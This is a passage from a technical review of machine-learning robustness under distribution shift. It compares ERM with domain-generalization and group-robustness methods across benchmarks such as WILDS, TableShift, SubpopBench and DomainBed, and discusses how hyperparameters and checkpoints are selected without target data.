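| Group DRO | 93.7 | 85.5 | 68.4 (7.3) |

ERM's scores at the test hospital have a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so two runs that differ only in their random seed will typically end about 7 points apart. If the scores are roughly normal, comparing one run of each method would put Group DRO ahead of ERM about four times in ten. Averages over ten runs vary less, but ERM's 1.9-point lead over Group DRO is still smaller than its standard error of about 3 points. Its 10.8-point lead over CORAL is more than three times the standard error.

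CORAL had the highest accuracy on the training hospitals and tied for the highest on the validation hospital, so its poor result on the test hospital could not have been predicted from the others. The search chose the smallest available penalty weight for both CORAL and IRM. The ranking is based on a single test hospital. The ten seeds show how much results vary between training runs, but not how much they would change at a sixth hospital.

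Koh and colleagues also checked whether the test hospital's slides were just harder to classify. They moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. ERM's accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so a model can do much better on them after training on a little of the hospital's own data. The added slide held only about 6% of the test patches, yet it helped far more than any of the three algorithms. Training on a labeled slide from the test hospital is no longer domain generalization, but for many users it will be more practical.

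These hospitals are known to differ mainly in how their laboratories stain tissue, which changes its colour. Koh and colleagues report that colour augmentation designed for stains closed the gap on another version of the dataset. Their baselines used no such augmentation and were trained from random initial weights, so ERM's 70.3% is not the best that standard training can do. The WILDS leaderboard has one Camelyon17 track for general algorithms, without colour augmentation or pretraining, and another that allows both. Entries need ten seeds instead of the usual three because results vary so much between runs.

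### The exception on CivilComments

In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or harmless. A model can learn to associate toxicity with mentions of a group, such as Muslims or Black people, and then flag harmless comments. For each of eight identities, Koh and colleagues measure a model's accuracy separately on the toxic and harmless comments that mention it, and they report the lowest result. Group DRO raises this lowest accuracy from 56.0% to 70.0%, a gain well beyond the standard deviations of 3.6 and 2.0 points.

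All eight identities occur in the training data, so this is subpopulation shift, where reweighting can help. CORAL and IRM gain 9.6 and 10.3 points, which Koh and colleagues attribute to sampling the minority domain more often rather than to the penalties. Even Group DRO's 70.0% is 22.2 points below ERM's average accuracy over all comments.

### Tables and causal features

Much of the data in hospitals, banks and government offices comes as tables. The usual baseline on such data is often gradient-boosted trees, which add small decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it. They are at least as good as neural networks on many tasks. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks, with 100 tuning trials for each method on each task. The shifts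 include new schools, other regions of the United States and patients with other types of insurance. Domain generalization methods could run only on the ten tasks that have more than one source domain.

No method consistently beat the boosted trees. Several domain generalization and robustness methods did have smaller gaps between their performance on familiar and new domains, but Gardner and colleagues found that this was because they did worse on familiar data, not because they did better on new data. For example, a model that scores 80% on familiar data and 78% on new data has a smaller gap than one that scores 85% and 80%, but it is worse on both. The robustness methods ran on a plain neural network, so they trailed the trees partly because of the type of model. Gardner and colleagues also tried a few combinations of robust objectives with networks designed for tables, but these did not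 change the overall result.

The gap varied widely between tasks. The best tuned tree model lost 34.5 points of accuracy when predicting whether pupils at new schools would answer their next question correctly, but only 1.3 points when predicting incomes in another region. Across tasks and models, the gap correlated at about 0.7 with the change in how common each label was. Methods designed for changed label proportions did not remove the gap and often lowered accuracy on both the original and the shifted data.

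Part of that correlation may arise because the target data is harder to predict, rather than because models fail to generalize. TableShift measures the gap between source and target accuracy, which is the left-hand side of the equation above. If 90% of source rows and 60% of target rows have the same label, a rule that always predicts that label has a gap of 30 points, even though it has learned no pattern that the shift could break. No training algorithm can remove a difference in how predictable the two populations are.

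Tables also make it easier to test whether, as is often supposed, models cope better with new domains when they use only features that cause the outcome and leave out those that merely accompany it. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) selected causal features by hand for 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Models that used every available feature were, without exception, more accurate than models restricted to causal features, on both familiar and new domains. The causal models' accuracy also fell by at least as much between familiar and new domains. Nastl and Hardt also report that recent causal methods for domain generalization did no better than ordinary predictors trained on the causal features.

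A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), disputes what this result means. The relation between several of the selected causal features and the label changed between domains, while some non-causal features stayed reliable. A model with all the features could use the reliable ones, causal or not. On this reading, the experiment shows that the assumptions behind causal generalization did not hold in these datasets, and it leaves open whether causal models would predict better where those assumptions do hold. The objection is fair in theory, but it is less help to someone using tabular data to predict for a new region, who has to choose features before knowing which will stay reliable.

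### Changes over time and text

Data from the same source can form new domains over time, as news topics and hospital practices change. *Wild-Time* (2022) trains models on earlier examples and tests them on later ones. Its six tasks come from five datasets, which include news, health records and photographs of faces. The benchmark covers 13 approaches, including invariant learning, ensembles and continual learning, in which a model keeps updating as new data arrive. Accuracy fell considerably on later data in every task, and none of the approaches was consistently more robust than ERM. This extends the DomainBed result beyond penalty methods, because continual learning and ensembles change training in quite different ways.

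In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that many earlier tests on text were too easy to measure robustness properly, since a model may do well on a "new" dataset that hardly differs from its training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five language tasks with 20 datasets, chosen so that the new data are challenging and clearly different from the training data.

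Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to compare smaller language models, fine-tuned on task data, with five large language models of the time. With enough task data, the fine-tuned models were clearly better on examples like those in training. On data from other distributions, the large models did better when given a few examples in the prompt, with no further training for the task. Both kinds of model still struggled. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective, because the large models also differ in size and pretraining data. It does show that the most accurate model on text like its training data can be less accurate than another model on text from other distributions.

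### Several kinds of input at once

Some systems combine several kinds of input, such as the sound and the vibration of a motor. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark called MMDG-Bench to compare ERM with eight methods designed to make such systems work in new domains. They trained 7,402 networks on 95 combinations of source and target domains. For each method, they tried the default settings and ten randomly drawn alternatives, chose among them by training-domain validation, and averaged the final score over three seeds.

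The benchmark has two datasets for recognising actions in video. The domains are three different kitchens in EPIC-Kitchens, and humans, animals and cartoon figures in HAC. A third dataset is for finding faults in motors under new operating conditions, and three more datasets serve as domains for judging whether a speaker's sentiment is positive or negative. The table gives mean accuracy in percent for ERM and four of the eight methods compared with it. The action results use video, sound and optical flow, a record of how each part of the picture moves. The last column gives the accuracy of a model trained on the target domain itself.

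| Task | ERM | MOOSA | SimMMDG | MBCD | GMP | Trained on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, EPIC-Kitchens | 63.0 | 67.5 | 68.1 | 67.3 | 64.8 | 74.5 |
| Actions, HAC | 67.9 | 70.2 | 69.4 | 71.3 | 69.9 | 91.7 |
| Motor faults | 69.9 | 78.2 | 73.8 | 69.1 | 77.5 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment | 65.6 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 75.2 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialized methods bring only marginal gains over ERM. Their sentiment results support this, since the best method, MOOSA, beats ERM by 1.0 point and four of the eight rivals do worse than ERM. But on motor faults MOOSA beats ERM by 8.3 points, and the gain is between 6.8 and 9.1 points under each of the four operating conditions, so it does not come from a single target.

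The rivals' lead in the other averages is also larger than "marginal" suggests. Dong and colleagues report ten averages for models trained on several sources, covering four combinations of inputs for each of the two action datasets, plus motors and sentiment. With eight rivals, that gives 80 comparisons with ERM, and the rival is ahead in 71. MOOSA, CMRF and JAT beat ERM on all ten averages. MOOSA's mean lead is 3.5 points, compared with CORAL's 0.9 in the DomainBed averages. The 80 comparisons are not independent, since 64 come from the same two video datasets, and the averages have no error bars. Even so, ERM looks weaker here than on single images.

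One possible reason is that these methods may improve how a model uses several inputs on any data, familiar or new, without making it more robust to the shift itself. MOOSA adds training tasks in which the network predicts one kind of input from another and puts shuffled pieces back in order, and it balances how much each input contributes. Several of the other methods also try to stop one input from dominating. Comparing the methods' accuracy on the source domains would help to separate better use of the inputs from robustness to the shift.

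The ranking of the methods is less stable than their overall advantage over ERM. MBCD has the best average on EPIC-Kitchens when the inputs are video and sound, but finishes last on motor faults, below ERM. GMP comes second on motor faults but trails ERM by 3.3 points on sentiment. A developer who picked a method by its results on kitchen videos could easily lose accuracy on another task. All methods remain far below a model trained on the target's own data, by more than 20 points on motor faults.

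### Smartphones in new pockets and positions

The largest of these comparisons covers a single task, identifying whether a smartphone's owner is walking, running or climbing stairs from a few seconds of acceleration and rotation readings. In *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition*, Napoli and Borin (2026) ran 410,400 experiments with four networks and 13 training objectives, including ERM. In one scenario, the target is another set of recordings, often with different people, phones and procedures. In the other, only the phone's position changes, for instance from the waist to the shin.

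Changing the phone's position alters the data more than changing the data collection does, although it looks like a simpler change. Napoli and Borin trained a classifier to tell pairs of domains apart and rescaled its accuracy so that 0 means indistinguishable and 1 means perfectly separable. Pairs that differed only in phone position averaged 0.91, compared with 0.78 for pairs from different data collections with roughly the same position. ERM's accuracy was also about 20 points lower on new positions than on new data collections.

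No alternative objective significantly beat ERM overall in either scenario. On new sets of recordings, several were significantly worse, and the best, ERM++, was 0.8 points ahead, a difference that was not significant. ERM++ changes the training recipe in several ways, including warming up the classifier and averaging model weights. Every objective, including ERM, drew equal numbers of examples from each source domain, so differences in domain weighting cannot explain the result. Tuning again mattered a great deal. VREx averaged 7.0 points below ERM on new sets of recordings across all the settings searched, rather than just the selected ones.

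Some changes outside the training objective helped more than changes to it. Napoli and Borin tested dynamic domain generalization (DDG), in which the network adjusts its filters to each input by mixing several learned templates. With ERM as the objective, DDG significantly raised accuracy on new sets of recordings, by 1.4 points on average. One of the four networks, a transformer, gained 5.7 points on new sets of recordings and 6.5 points on new phone positions. Two other modifications lowered average accuracy on new sets of recordings. One of the methods they tried for pretraining without labels on the source domains significantly raised accuracy on new phone positions, by 1.9 points.

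Combining methods raised accuracy further. ERM++ with DDG reached 70.5% on new sets of recordings, 2.9 points above plain ERM, and the same pair with pretraining reached 52.5% on new positions, a gain of 4.9 points. These two figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Napoli and Borin used source data to choose the settings within each combination, but they ranked the 260 combinations by accuracy on the target domains, so part of the best one's lead will be due to chance.

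## Do robustness methods help groups that are rare in the training data?

Under subpopulation shift, methods are judged by their accuracy on the worst-performing group, and even rare groups usually have some examples in the training data. In WILDS, the robustness methods clearly beat ERM on CivilComments, which has this kind of shift. Later comparisons found similar gains on some datasets and none on others, and simple data balancing produces most of the gains.

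### Four types of subpopulation shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, treat each input as a combination of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which indicate the label $y$, and an attribute $a$, such as the background of a photograph. Bayes' theorem then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x_{\text{core}} \mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})} \cdot \frac{P(a \mid y, x_{\text{core}})}{P(a \mid x_{\text{core}})} \cdot P(y)$$

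Yang and colleagues assume that the core factor is the same in training and test, so any shift must come from the attribute factor or from the class frequencies $P(y)$.

Waterbirds, which consists of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, shows how large the attribute factor can be. Bird and background match in 95% of the training images. The rarer type of bird appears 1,057 times on its usual background and 56 times on the other, the smallest of the four groups. If the core features are left out, the attribute factor for this type is

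$$\frac{1057/1113}{1241/4795} \approx 3.7 \quad \text{(usual background)}, \qquad \frac{56/1113}{3554/4795} \approx 0.07 \quad \text{(other background)}$$

The background alone raises the probability of this type of bird from 23%, its share of the images, to 85%, or lowers it to 1.6%. If a model could identify every bird by its shape, the background would add no information, and the full attribute factor would equal 1. The correlation does harm when the model has incomplete information about the bird or its final prediction gives the background too much weight.

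The framework has four basic types of shift:

| Type | In training | At test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | The attribute helps to predict the label | It does not |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attribute values are much rarer than others | They are equally common |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | They are equally common |
| Unseen attributes | Some attribute values never occur | They occur |

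Real datasets often combine several of these, and Waterbirds has all but the last. Unseen attributes bring back the problem of domain generalization.

### Results by type of shift

For their benchmark, SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues trained over 10,000 models with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. They tried 16 random hyperparameter settings for each algorithm, then ran the best one with three seeds. The main results are for the setting where attributes are unknown in both the training and validation data, so methods that normally use groups, such as Group DRO, treat each class as a group.

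Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance, but hardly at all with attribute imbalance or unseen attributes. Six of the datasets have only one type of shift, which makes the pattern easier to check. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last column shows the best of 16 alternatives to ERM, chosen by test accuracy, so it overstates the accuracy a user could expect.

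| Dataset | Task | Type of shift | ERM | Group DRO | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Tell cats from dogs | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 83.1 | 85.1 |
| MIMICNotes | Predict death from clinical notes | Class imbalance | 80.4 | 83.7 | 84.0 |
| MultiNLI | Relate two sentences | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 64.1 | 66.8 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Detect disease in chest X-rays | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.7 |
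| ImageNetBG | Recognise objects on new backgrounds | Unseen attributes | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| Living17 | Recognise new varieties of animals | Unseen attributes | 27.7 | 31.1 | 33.1 |

On the two datasets with attribute imbalance, the best of the 16 methods gains at most 0.4 points. Living17 fits the conclusion less well, since several methods gain between 3 and 5 points there. The largest gains are on datasets with several types of shift. Retraining only the network's last layer raises worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 41.7% to 75.8% on CheXpert, another set of chest X-rays.

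The CheXpert gain may come more from a weak baseline than from the methods. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) trained ERM for longer and with stronger image augmentation, and ERM reached 75.6% on CheXpert, higher than Group DRO's 74.7% in SubpopBench. CheXpert accounts for 60% of Group DRO's 4.6-point average lead over ERM across the 12 datasets. The new recipe also raised ERM to 86.4% on ImageNetBG, well above every method in SubpopBench. But spurious correlations remained a problem, with ERM reaching only 77.9% on Waterbirds and 66.5% on CelebA, where models must tell whether a celebrity in a photograph has blond hair.

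To and colleagues also report progress on unseen attributes. Their method keeps ERM's features fixed and adds an ensemble of 15 classifiers, each comparing an image with one learned prototype per class. A penalty keeps the prototypes different from one another, so that some classifiers may rely on features that others ignore. Without group labels, the ensemble raised worst-group accuracy on Living17 from 53.3% to 63.0% and on ImageNetBG from 86.4% to 88.1%. But it trained on validation data that ERM had not trained on, which may explain part of the gain.

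On NICO++, a third dataset with unseen attributes, the ensemble's score rose from 33.3% to 50.0%, and neither figure varied between seeds. Simple fractions like one third and one half suggest that the worst groups contain only a handful of test images. If so, one or two images could account for the 17-point gain.

### The cost in false alarms

Higher worst-group accuracy can come with more false alarms. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the two groups are the ill and the healthy. A model that detects 60 of the ill and wrongly flags 20 healthy people has a worst-group accuracy of 60%, and 75% of its alarms are correct. If the model detects 85 of the ill at a lower threshold but also flags 135 healthy people, worst-group accuracy rises to 85% and the share of correct alarms falls to 39%.

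Yang and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between worst-group accuracy and worst-case precision across the models in SubpopBench, on the datasets they examined. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. They warn against using worst-group accuracy as the only measure, particularly in medical diagnosis. Which model is better depends on how much harm a missed illness does compared with a false alarm, and neither measure accounts for that.

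### Balancing the data

The simplest way to help a rare group is to make it less rare in training. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared four ways of doing this against ERM, Group DRO and Just Train Twice (JTT). The four ways balance either the classes or the groups, either by drawing rare examples more often (reweighting) or by discarding common ones (subsampling). JTT trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one on data in which the first model's mistakes are repeated many times. The researchers ran each method with 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, five times each, and chose among the combinations using a validation set with group labels.

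| Method | Group labels in training | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| JTT | No | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Class reweighting | No | 82.9 | 86.1 | 68.0 | 67.5 | 76.2 |
| Class subsampling | No | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Group reweighting | Yes | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
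| Group subsampling | Yes | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Group subsampling cuts every group to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds, that leaves 4 × 56 = 224 of the 4,795 images, yet the resulting model has the highest worst-group accuracy in the table. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that either the benchmark tasks are too easy or the reweighting methods make poor use of the rest of the data.

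Group DRO's lead over group subsampling comes entirely from MultiNLI. On the other three datasets, subsampling is ahead by 0.9 points on average. In MultiNLI, words such as "no" and "never" tend to appear with the label "contradiction", but only about 7% of the training examples contain one. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that balancing is too drastic for such a mild correlation. Subsampling would keep only 9,126 of the 206,175 sentence pairs, while Group DRO can reweight the groups and still learn from every pair.

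Reweighting and subsampling also behave differently when training runs for a long time. A large network can eventually fit every training example, and reweighting examples it already fits may barely move the boundary between classes. For linear classifiers on separable data, the final boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it, whatever their positive weights. Subsampling removes some of those examples. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak regularization and no early stopping, group reweighting lost 12 points on average and Group DRO lost 10.3, but group subsampling lost only 1.5.

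### Retraining the last layer

A network that has learned the right features can still have low worst-group accuracy because it gives too much weight to others, such as the background of an image. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) used ERM to train networks on a version of Waterbirds, then tested them on birds against plain grey. Worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with the original backgrounds and 93.7% with grey ones. When bird and background matched in every training image, removing the backgrounds at test time still raised worst-group accuracy from 38.4% to 94.0%.

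Kirichenko and colleagues therefore proposed deep feature reweighting, or DFR:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, unbalanced data.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns features into a prediction.
3. Discard that layer and train a new one on a small set in which all groups are the same size.

The small set came from the validation data. The table compares the results with those of Group DRO, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Mean accuracy weights each group by its share of the training data.

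| Dataset | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | DFR, worst group | ERM, mean | DFR, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 91.4 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

On three of the four datasets, a new last layer protects rare groups about as well as Group DRO but lowers mean accuracy by 4 to 5 points.

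In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that Group DRO learns better features than ERM. On Waterbirds, ERM scored 68.8% and Group DRO 90.6%. After both had their last layers retrained in the same way, ERM scored 91.1% and Group DRO 90.0%. Across all the datasets, no group method beat ERM by more than 1 to 2 points after retraining. However, Waterbirds is a weak test of feature learning, because an ImageNet network that had never trained on the Waterbirds training images reached 88.2% when only its last layer was retrained.

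SubpopBench supports this account only for some shifts. With the features fixed, training the classifier on balanced data improved worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points under spurious correlations and 11.9 under class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for unseen attributes. Balancing the data used to learn the features improved accuracy by 1.1 points under attribute imbalance but did not improve it under the other shifts. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested DFR on medical data and found that it can help the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

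Some later methods seemed to get a similar benefit without a group-balanced set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found no support in their experiments for their initial hypothesis that retraining inherently favours robust classifiers. They then varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1, separately for the original training data and for the data used to retrain the last layer. They kept the amount of data constant and gave the ERM comparison model all of it. Retraining brought significant gains only when its data were better balanced than the original training data.

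Hill and colleagues found hidden group balancing in the methods that had seemed not to use it. One, automatic feature reweighting, gives an example more weight when an initial model assigns a low probability to its correct label. Such examples often come from rare groups, so the weighting roughly balances the groups. Another method's Waterbirds classifier was retrained on validation images, which were already more balanced than the training images.

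Equal group sizes are not always best, though. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues saw worst-group accuracy fall as the groups approached equal size. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) compares a balanced allocation of training data with one guided by gradients, which estimate how a change in the mix would affect accuracy. The guided allocation had higher worst-group accuracy in every combination of dataset and configuration tested. Better algorithms for choosing the data may therefore still improve worst-group accuracy, even if the training objective stays the same.

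### How much the group labels contribute

The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues shows roughly how much each step contributes. Class reweighting, which needs no group labels in training, improves on ERM by 2.7 points on average. Using group labels to reweight groups instead of classes adds 2.2 points. Replacing group reweighting with Group DRO adds another 2.1, entirely because of the results on MultiNLI.

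Group labels had a larger effect when used to choose settings. When Idrissi and colleagues selected models by average validation accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, the seven methods lost between 10.4 and 24.4 points. ERM lost 15.6. This helps explain why published baselines differ so much. On CelebA, ERM's worst-group accuracy is 46.9% in the results of Kirichenko and colleagues and 79.7% in those of Idrissi and colleagues, who tuned it with group labels. Group DRO's lead over ERM is 42.0 points in the first set of results and 7.2 in the second.

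Methods described as working without group labels often still use them to select models. *ProME* (2026), for example, infers groups in the training data but selects its models using a validation set with known groups. Kirichenko and colleagues argue that anyone who has such a set should also train on it, as DFR does. When no group labels exist, Yang and colleagues found that selecting models by accuracy on the worst class reduced performance by less than 2 points on average.

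## How are settings chosen without data from the target domain?

Idrissi and colleagues could choose good settings for rare groups because their validation data contained labelled examples of those groups. A developer facing a new domain has no such examples, but must still choose settings for any training algorithm, such as the learning rate, the weight of a penalty and when to stop training.

In ordinary machine learning, developers hold back some training data, try many hyperparameter settings and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the held-back examples. This works because those examples come from the same distribution as the data the model will be used on. In domain generalization the target data come from a different distribution, so choosing a validation set means making an assumption about the target. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore treat model selection as part of the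 learning problem and regard an algorithm as incomplete if its designers do not say how to choose its hyperparameters.

### Three criteria and their assumptions

Take a tumour detector with source hospitals A, B and C and target hospital D. As in DomainBed, each hospital's data is split into a large part, marked 1, and a small part, marked 2. Let $f_h$ be the model trained with hyperparameters $h$ on $A_1$, $B_1$ and $C_1$.

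Training-domain validation picks the settings with the highest accuracy on the small parts of the source data:

$$\hat h = \arg\max_h \; \mathrm{Acc}(f_h;\; A_2 \cup B_2 \cup C_2)$$

This approach assumes that the target resembles the sources. Accuracy may differ at hospital D, but the model that ranks first at the known hospitals should also rank near the top there.

Leave-one-domain-out validation rehearses the move to a new hospital. For each setting, the developer trains three models, each without one of the source hospitals, and tests each model on the hospital it missed:

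$$\hat h = \arg\max_h \; \tfrac{1}{3}\Big[\mathrm{Acc}(f_h^{BC};\, A_1) + \mathrm{Acc}(f_h^{AC};\, B_1) + \mathrm{Acc}(f_h^{AB};\, C_1)\Big]$$

The superscripts name the hospitals used for training. A final model is then trained on all three hospitals with the selected settings. This criterion assumes that the three hospitals and D are drawn from the same population. Three hospitals are a small sample, and settings that suit training on two hospitals may not suit training on three. The amount of computation also grows with the number of source domains, because every setting needs one model per domain.

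Oracle selection uses labelled data from the target itself:

$$\hat h = \arg\max_h \; \mathrm{Acc}(f_h;\; D_2)$$

The reported score then comes from $D_1$, so the choice and the score depend on different images. A researcher with unlimited access to D could train on its data, so DomainBed allows only one evaluation per model. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also tried limiting the number of target examples, but the results varied too much. Their oracle can be too optimistic because it uses target data, or too pessimistic because it cannot pick an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

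### What the choice is worth in DomainBed

The table shows how accuracy changes with the criterion for ERM and IRM.

| Dataset | ERM, training-domain | ERM, leave-one-out | ERM, oracle | IRM, training-domain | IRM, leave-one-out | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 51.5 | 36.7 | 57.8 | 52.0 | 40.3 | 67.7 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.7 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.2 | 77.6 | 78.5 | 76.3 | 76.9 |
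| PACS | 85.5 | 83.0 | 86.7 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 65.7 | 66.4 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 41.4 | 53.0 | 47.6 | 41.2 | 50.5 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 40.6 | 41.3 | 33.9 | 33.5 | 28.0 |
| Average | 66.6 | 63.2 | 68.7 | 65.4 | 62.0 | 66.9 |

Oracle selection raises ERM's average accuracy by 2.1 points, more than twice CORAL's lead over ERM under training-domain validation. (The text of the DomainBed study gives 2.3 points, which does not match its own table.) About 90% of the gain comes from Colored MNIST and TerraIncognita, and the gain on the other five datasets averages 0.3 points.

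IRM scores 15.7 points higher on Colored MNIST with the oracle than without it. When the reversed domain is the target, the colour rule scores higher than the shape rule on source data, so even a very large validation set from the sources would favour the colour rule. On DomainNet, IRM scores 5.9 points lower with the oracle. Its results there vary widely between repetitions, but the drop illustrates that this oracle is not a strict upper limit.

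Leave-one-domain-out validation, which looks closest to the real task, lowers ERM's average accuracy by 3.4 points compared with training-domain validation. Over 60% of that loss comes from Colored MNIST, which may be because the method selects settings under which training fails. Suppose the sources are the reversed domain and the one where colour agrees with the label 80% of the time. A model that learns the colour rule in one of them is right only 10% or 20% of the time in the other, so it scores worse in validation than a model that has learned nothing, which is right 50% of the time. The selected settings would then give about 50% on the target, where relying on colour and shape would have given over 70%. The same happens when the 80% domain is the target. If the reversed domain is the target, the colour rule works in both sources, so it passes validation and gives about 10% on the target.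 The mean of 50, 50 and 10 is 36.7, which matches ERM's score on Colored MNIST.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not conclude that training-domain validation is the right method. They see the oracle's advantage as room for better criteria.

### Leads that come from unequal tuning

IRM averages 66.9% with oracle selection, while ERM averages 66.6% with training-domain validation. A paper that compared these two figures would find IRM better, although IRM trails ERM whenever both use the same selection criterion. The same unequal comparison would put all thirteen of DomainBed's alternatives ahead of ERM. When every method uses oracle selection, only CORAL and Mixup beat ERM, by 0.5 and 0.3 points.

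Tuning on the target domain can produce a lead even if the settings have no effect. If 20 runs differ only by chance, and their target accuracies are roughly normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best run will on average score about $1.87\sigma$ above the mean. ERM's runs on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between random seeds. The best of 20 such runs would beat the average run by about 12 points, which is more than any difference between algorithms on that dataset.

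VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, has official training and test sets but no validation set, and many researchers tuned their published methods on the test set. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) reports that tuning and early stopping greatly affected accuracy on yes/no and number questions. It describes tuning on the test set as a subtle form of overfitting, since the benchmark is meant to simulate an unknown test distribution. Some researchers instead held out part of the training data and found it good enough for tuning or early stopping, even though it could not predict accuracy under the distribution shift.

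### A validation set from other new domains

For WILDS, Koh and colleagues tuned their models on domains outside both the training and test sets that differed from the training data in a similar way to the test domains. In iWildCam, the training, validation and test photographs come from three separate sets of cameras. This assumes that a model that works well on one set of new cameras will work well on another. Koh and colleagues found that choosing models with their validation sets worked at least as well as choosing them with held-out source data, in contrast to the DomainBed results for held-out domains.

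*OoD-Bench* (2021), another benchmark, uses the same approach instead of leave-one-domain-out validation, partly because leave-one-domain-out requires many models. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) compares selection on the training domains with selection on one designated validation domain. The second option represents a case where developers have limited data from an environment closer to the one where they will use the model.

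Researchers cannot train on the domains they hold out for validation. This hardly matters with hundreds of cameras, but Camelyon17 has only five hospitals, and its results show that performance at one validation hospital can be a poor guide to performance at the next. Even ERM makes slight use of domain labels under this procedure, because researchers need them to set up the validation set. The WILDS figures for familiar data also come from settings chosen on new domains, so they slightly understate the drops in performance.

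### Worst-class accuracy for rare groups

Under subpopulation shift, the usual validation set contains the rare groups but may lack group labels. Yang and colleagues tested which criterion best replaces worst-group accuracy when those labels are missing. For many methods on each dataset, they used each criterion to choose when to stop training and compared the result with an oracle that picks the stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on the test set. The table gives the loss in worst-group accuracy, in points.

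| Dataset | Class imbalance | Selection by worst-class accuracy | Selection by overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Yes | −5.0 | −18.6 |
| CheXpert | Yes | −0.4 | −30.9 |
| CivilComments | Yes | −3.2 | −13.7 |
| MIMICNotes | Yes | −0.1 | −19.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR | No | −0.9 | −5.1 |
| MetaShift | No | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| Average | | −1.8 | −15.0 |

Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracies for each class, comes second with a loss of 2.7 points. AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones, has a loss of 8.4 points.

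Choosing settings by worst-class accuracy instead of overall accuracy helps mainly when some labels are rare. It gains between 10 and 31 points on the four datasets with class imbalance, and 4.2 and 0.4 points on the other two. If 10% of patients are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy is 90% accurate overall but wrong about every ill patient. Choosing by worst-class accuracy rules out such a model without requiring knowledge of which groups the patients belong to.

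Worst-class accuracy is less helpful with a new domain. In the two ordinary source domains of Colored MNIST, the colour rule is more accurate than the shape rule on each label, so selecting by worst-class accuracy would favour colour, just as selecting by overall accuracy does. Worst-class accuracy works when the validation data already contain the failure in one of the classes, where overall accuracy can hide it.

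### Accuracy that swings during training

Choosing a checkpoint is also less reliable than it looks. In *Ensemble of Averages*, Arpit, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained ERM on five DomainBed datasets and measured accuracy regularly, every 300 steps for most datasets. On TerraIncognita, accuracy on the target domain rose and fell sharply within a single run while accuracy on the source domains changed smoothly, so a developer watching only the source domains would not notice the swings.

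Arpit and colleagues measured the problem by computing the rank correlation between the two accuracies across the checkpoints of a training run. The correlation is 1 if the checkpoints fall in the same order by either accuracy, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other. They repeated the test using a running average of the network's weights instead of the current weights. The table shows their results averaged over each dataset's target domains.

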